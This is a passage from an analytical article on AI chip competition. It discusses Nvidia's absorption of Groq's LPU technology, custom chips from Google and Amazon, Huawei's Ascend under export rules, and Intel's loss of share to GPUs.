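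OpenAI's results for Jalapeño are the best sign of a real efficiency gain, because a gain per watt doesn't depend on Nvidia's prices. But the comparison comes from OpenAI, uses rated power, and is with Blackwell, an older generation. Rubin's gains per watt over the GB300 in the September inference tests were similar to Jalapeño's over Blackwell.

### Buying what is available

Limited supply also makes sales a less reliable sign of which chip is better. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worse than Nvidia's H100, costing about as much for the same peak speed and drawing 30% more power. Chinese companies buy it largely because US export rules keep them from buying Nvidia's best chips and because their government wants domestic suppliers. DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 2.1 million Huawei chips in 2027, up 75%.

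Elsewhere, large buyers take whatever chips they can get from every supplier. Amazon plans to buy two million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, according to Mint's *Google, Amazon, OpenAI are making AI chips*, and Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy millions of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reports that Nvidia has told some of its biggest customers to expect price rises of more than 15% on many servers. If custom chips were clearly better for most work, Nvidia would probably struggle to raise prices while its rivals expanded.

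A company with its own chip doesn't avoid the shortage altogether. DIGITIMES expects 75% of advanced AI chips in 2027 to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Google's and Amazon's chips compete with Nvidia's for HBM and packaging. The owner does gain a separate place in the queue, but this helps mainly the largest buyers. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

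### How Nvidia absorbed a rival

Nvidia responded to earlier AI chips by adding tensor cores to its GPUs, and it has responded to specialised inference chips in much the same way. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder and other senior staff, in a deal that press reports valued at about $20 billion. That is 40 times the cost of designing an advanced chip and slightly more than Nvidia's research budget for its 2026 financial year, which Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang* puts at $18.5 billion. Nvidia was presumably paying for a finished design, a team and the removal of a competitor.

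Three months later Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU as part of its own product line. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：2030年ASIC將占整體AI server的出貨比例近40%* describes how it works with Vera Rubin:

1. Rubin GPUs handle prefill.
2. They also handle attention and store the KV cache, which is too large for the LPU's memory.
3. LPUs do the rest of the work of generating each token.
4. Nvidia's Dynamo software divides the work between them.

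Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, about twice as much as Groq's first chip, and a rack has 128 gigabytes, which implies 256 chips. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 in Nvidia's 4-bit format would almost fill three racks. The LPU still has the small memory that made Groq's first chip a poor choice for large models, but when paired with a GPU it no longer has to store everything and can specialise in the part of the job that suits it. AMD's plan to combine Taalas's hardwired chips with its own GPUs follows the same logic.

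Nvidia also earns money from chips it doesn't design. Amazon's Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, which lets customers connect other companies' chips to Nvidia's GPUs through Nvidia's links.

### Why CPU makers did not do the same

In 2021, Intel had more than two-thirds of the combined data-centre and AI chip revenue of Intel, Nvidia and AMD, and Nvidia had about 25%, according to Mreža. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had 86%. The comparison leaves out Google and Amazon, but it shows that the CPU makers missed the shift to GPUs.

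Intel tried to absorb the new technology by buying Nervana and Habana, but their chips were separate products with their own software. A programmer who had to leave the CPU anyway could choose Nvidia, whose software was more mature. Nvidia put its tensor cores inside GPUs, which its customers already used. Intel could not have done this as easily, because adding thousands of arithmetic units to a CPU would make it worse at its main job.

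Intel was also repeatedly late with its CPUs in 2021 and 2022, just before spending moved to GPUs. Most of its customers were buying CPUs for other work, so it had less reason to risk its main product on AI. Nvidia's customers all want faster AI, so it has good reason to add any specialised circuit that proves useful. It also has far more money to do so. Its revenue from AI chips approached $200 billion in 2025, nearly 400 times the revenue target that Intel had set for its accelerators and abandoned in 2024.

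The LPU is a harder test of this ability than tensor cores were. It has its own memory system and scheduling method, and Nvidia has to make two very different chips work as one. Business Today reports that Jensen Huang, who coordinated the company's chips, software and networks, has since left as chief executive, which adds some risk.

Companies also build custom chips to avoid paying Nvidia's margin, and that reason remains even if Nvidia absorbs its rivals' ideas. Google can copy useful features just as Nvidia can. DIGITIMES expects custom chips to outsell GPUs in units for the first time in 2027, with Nvidia's share down to 35% and Google's up to 31%. Nvidia could slow that shift by cutting its prices, but that would reduce the profit that funds its research and acquisitions.
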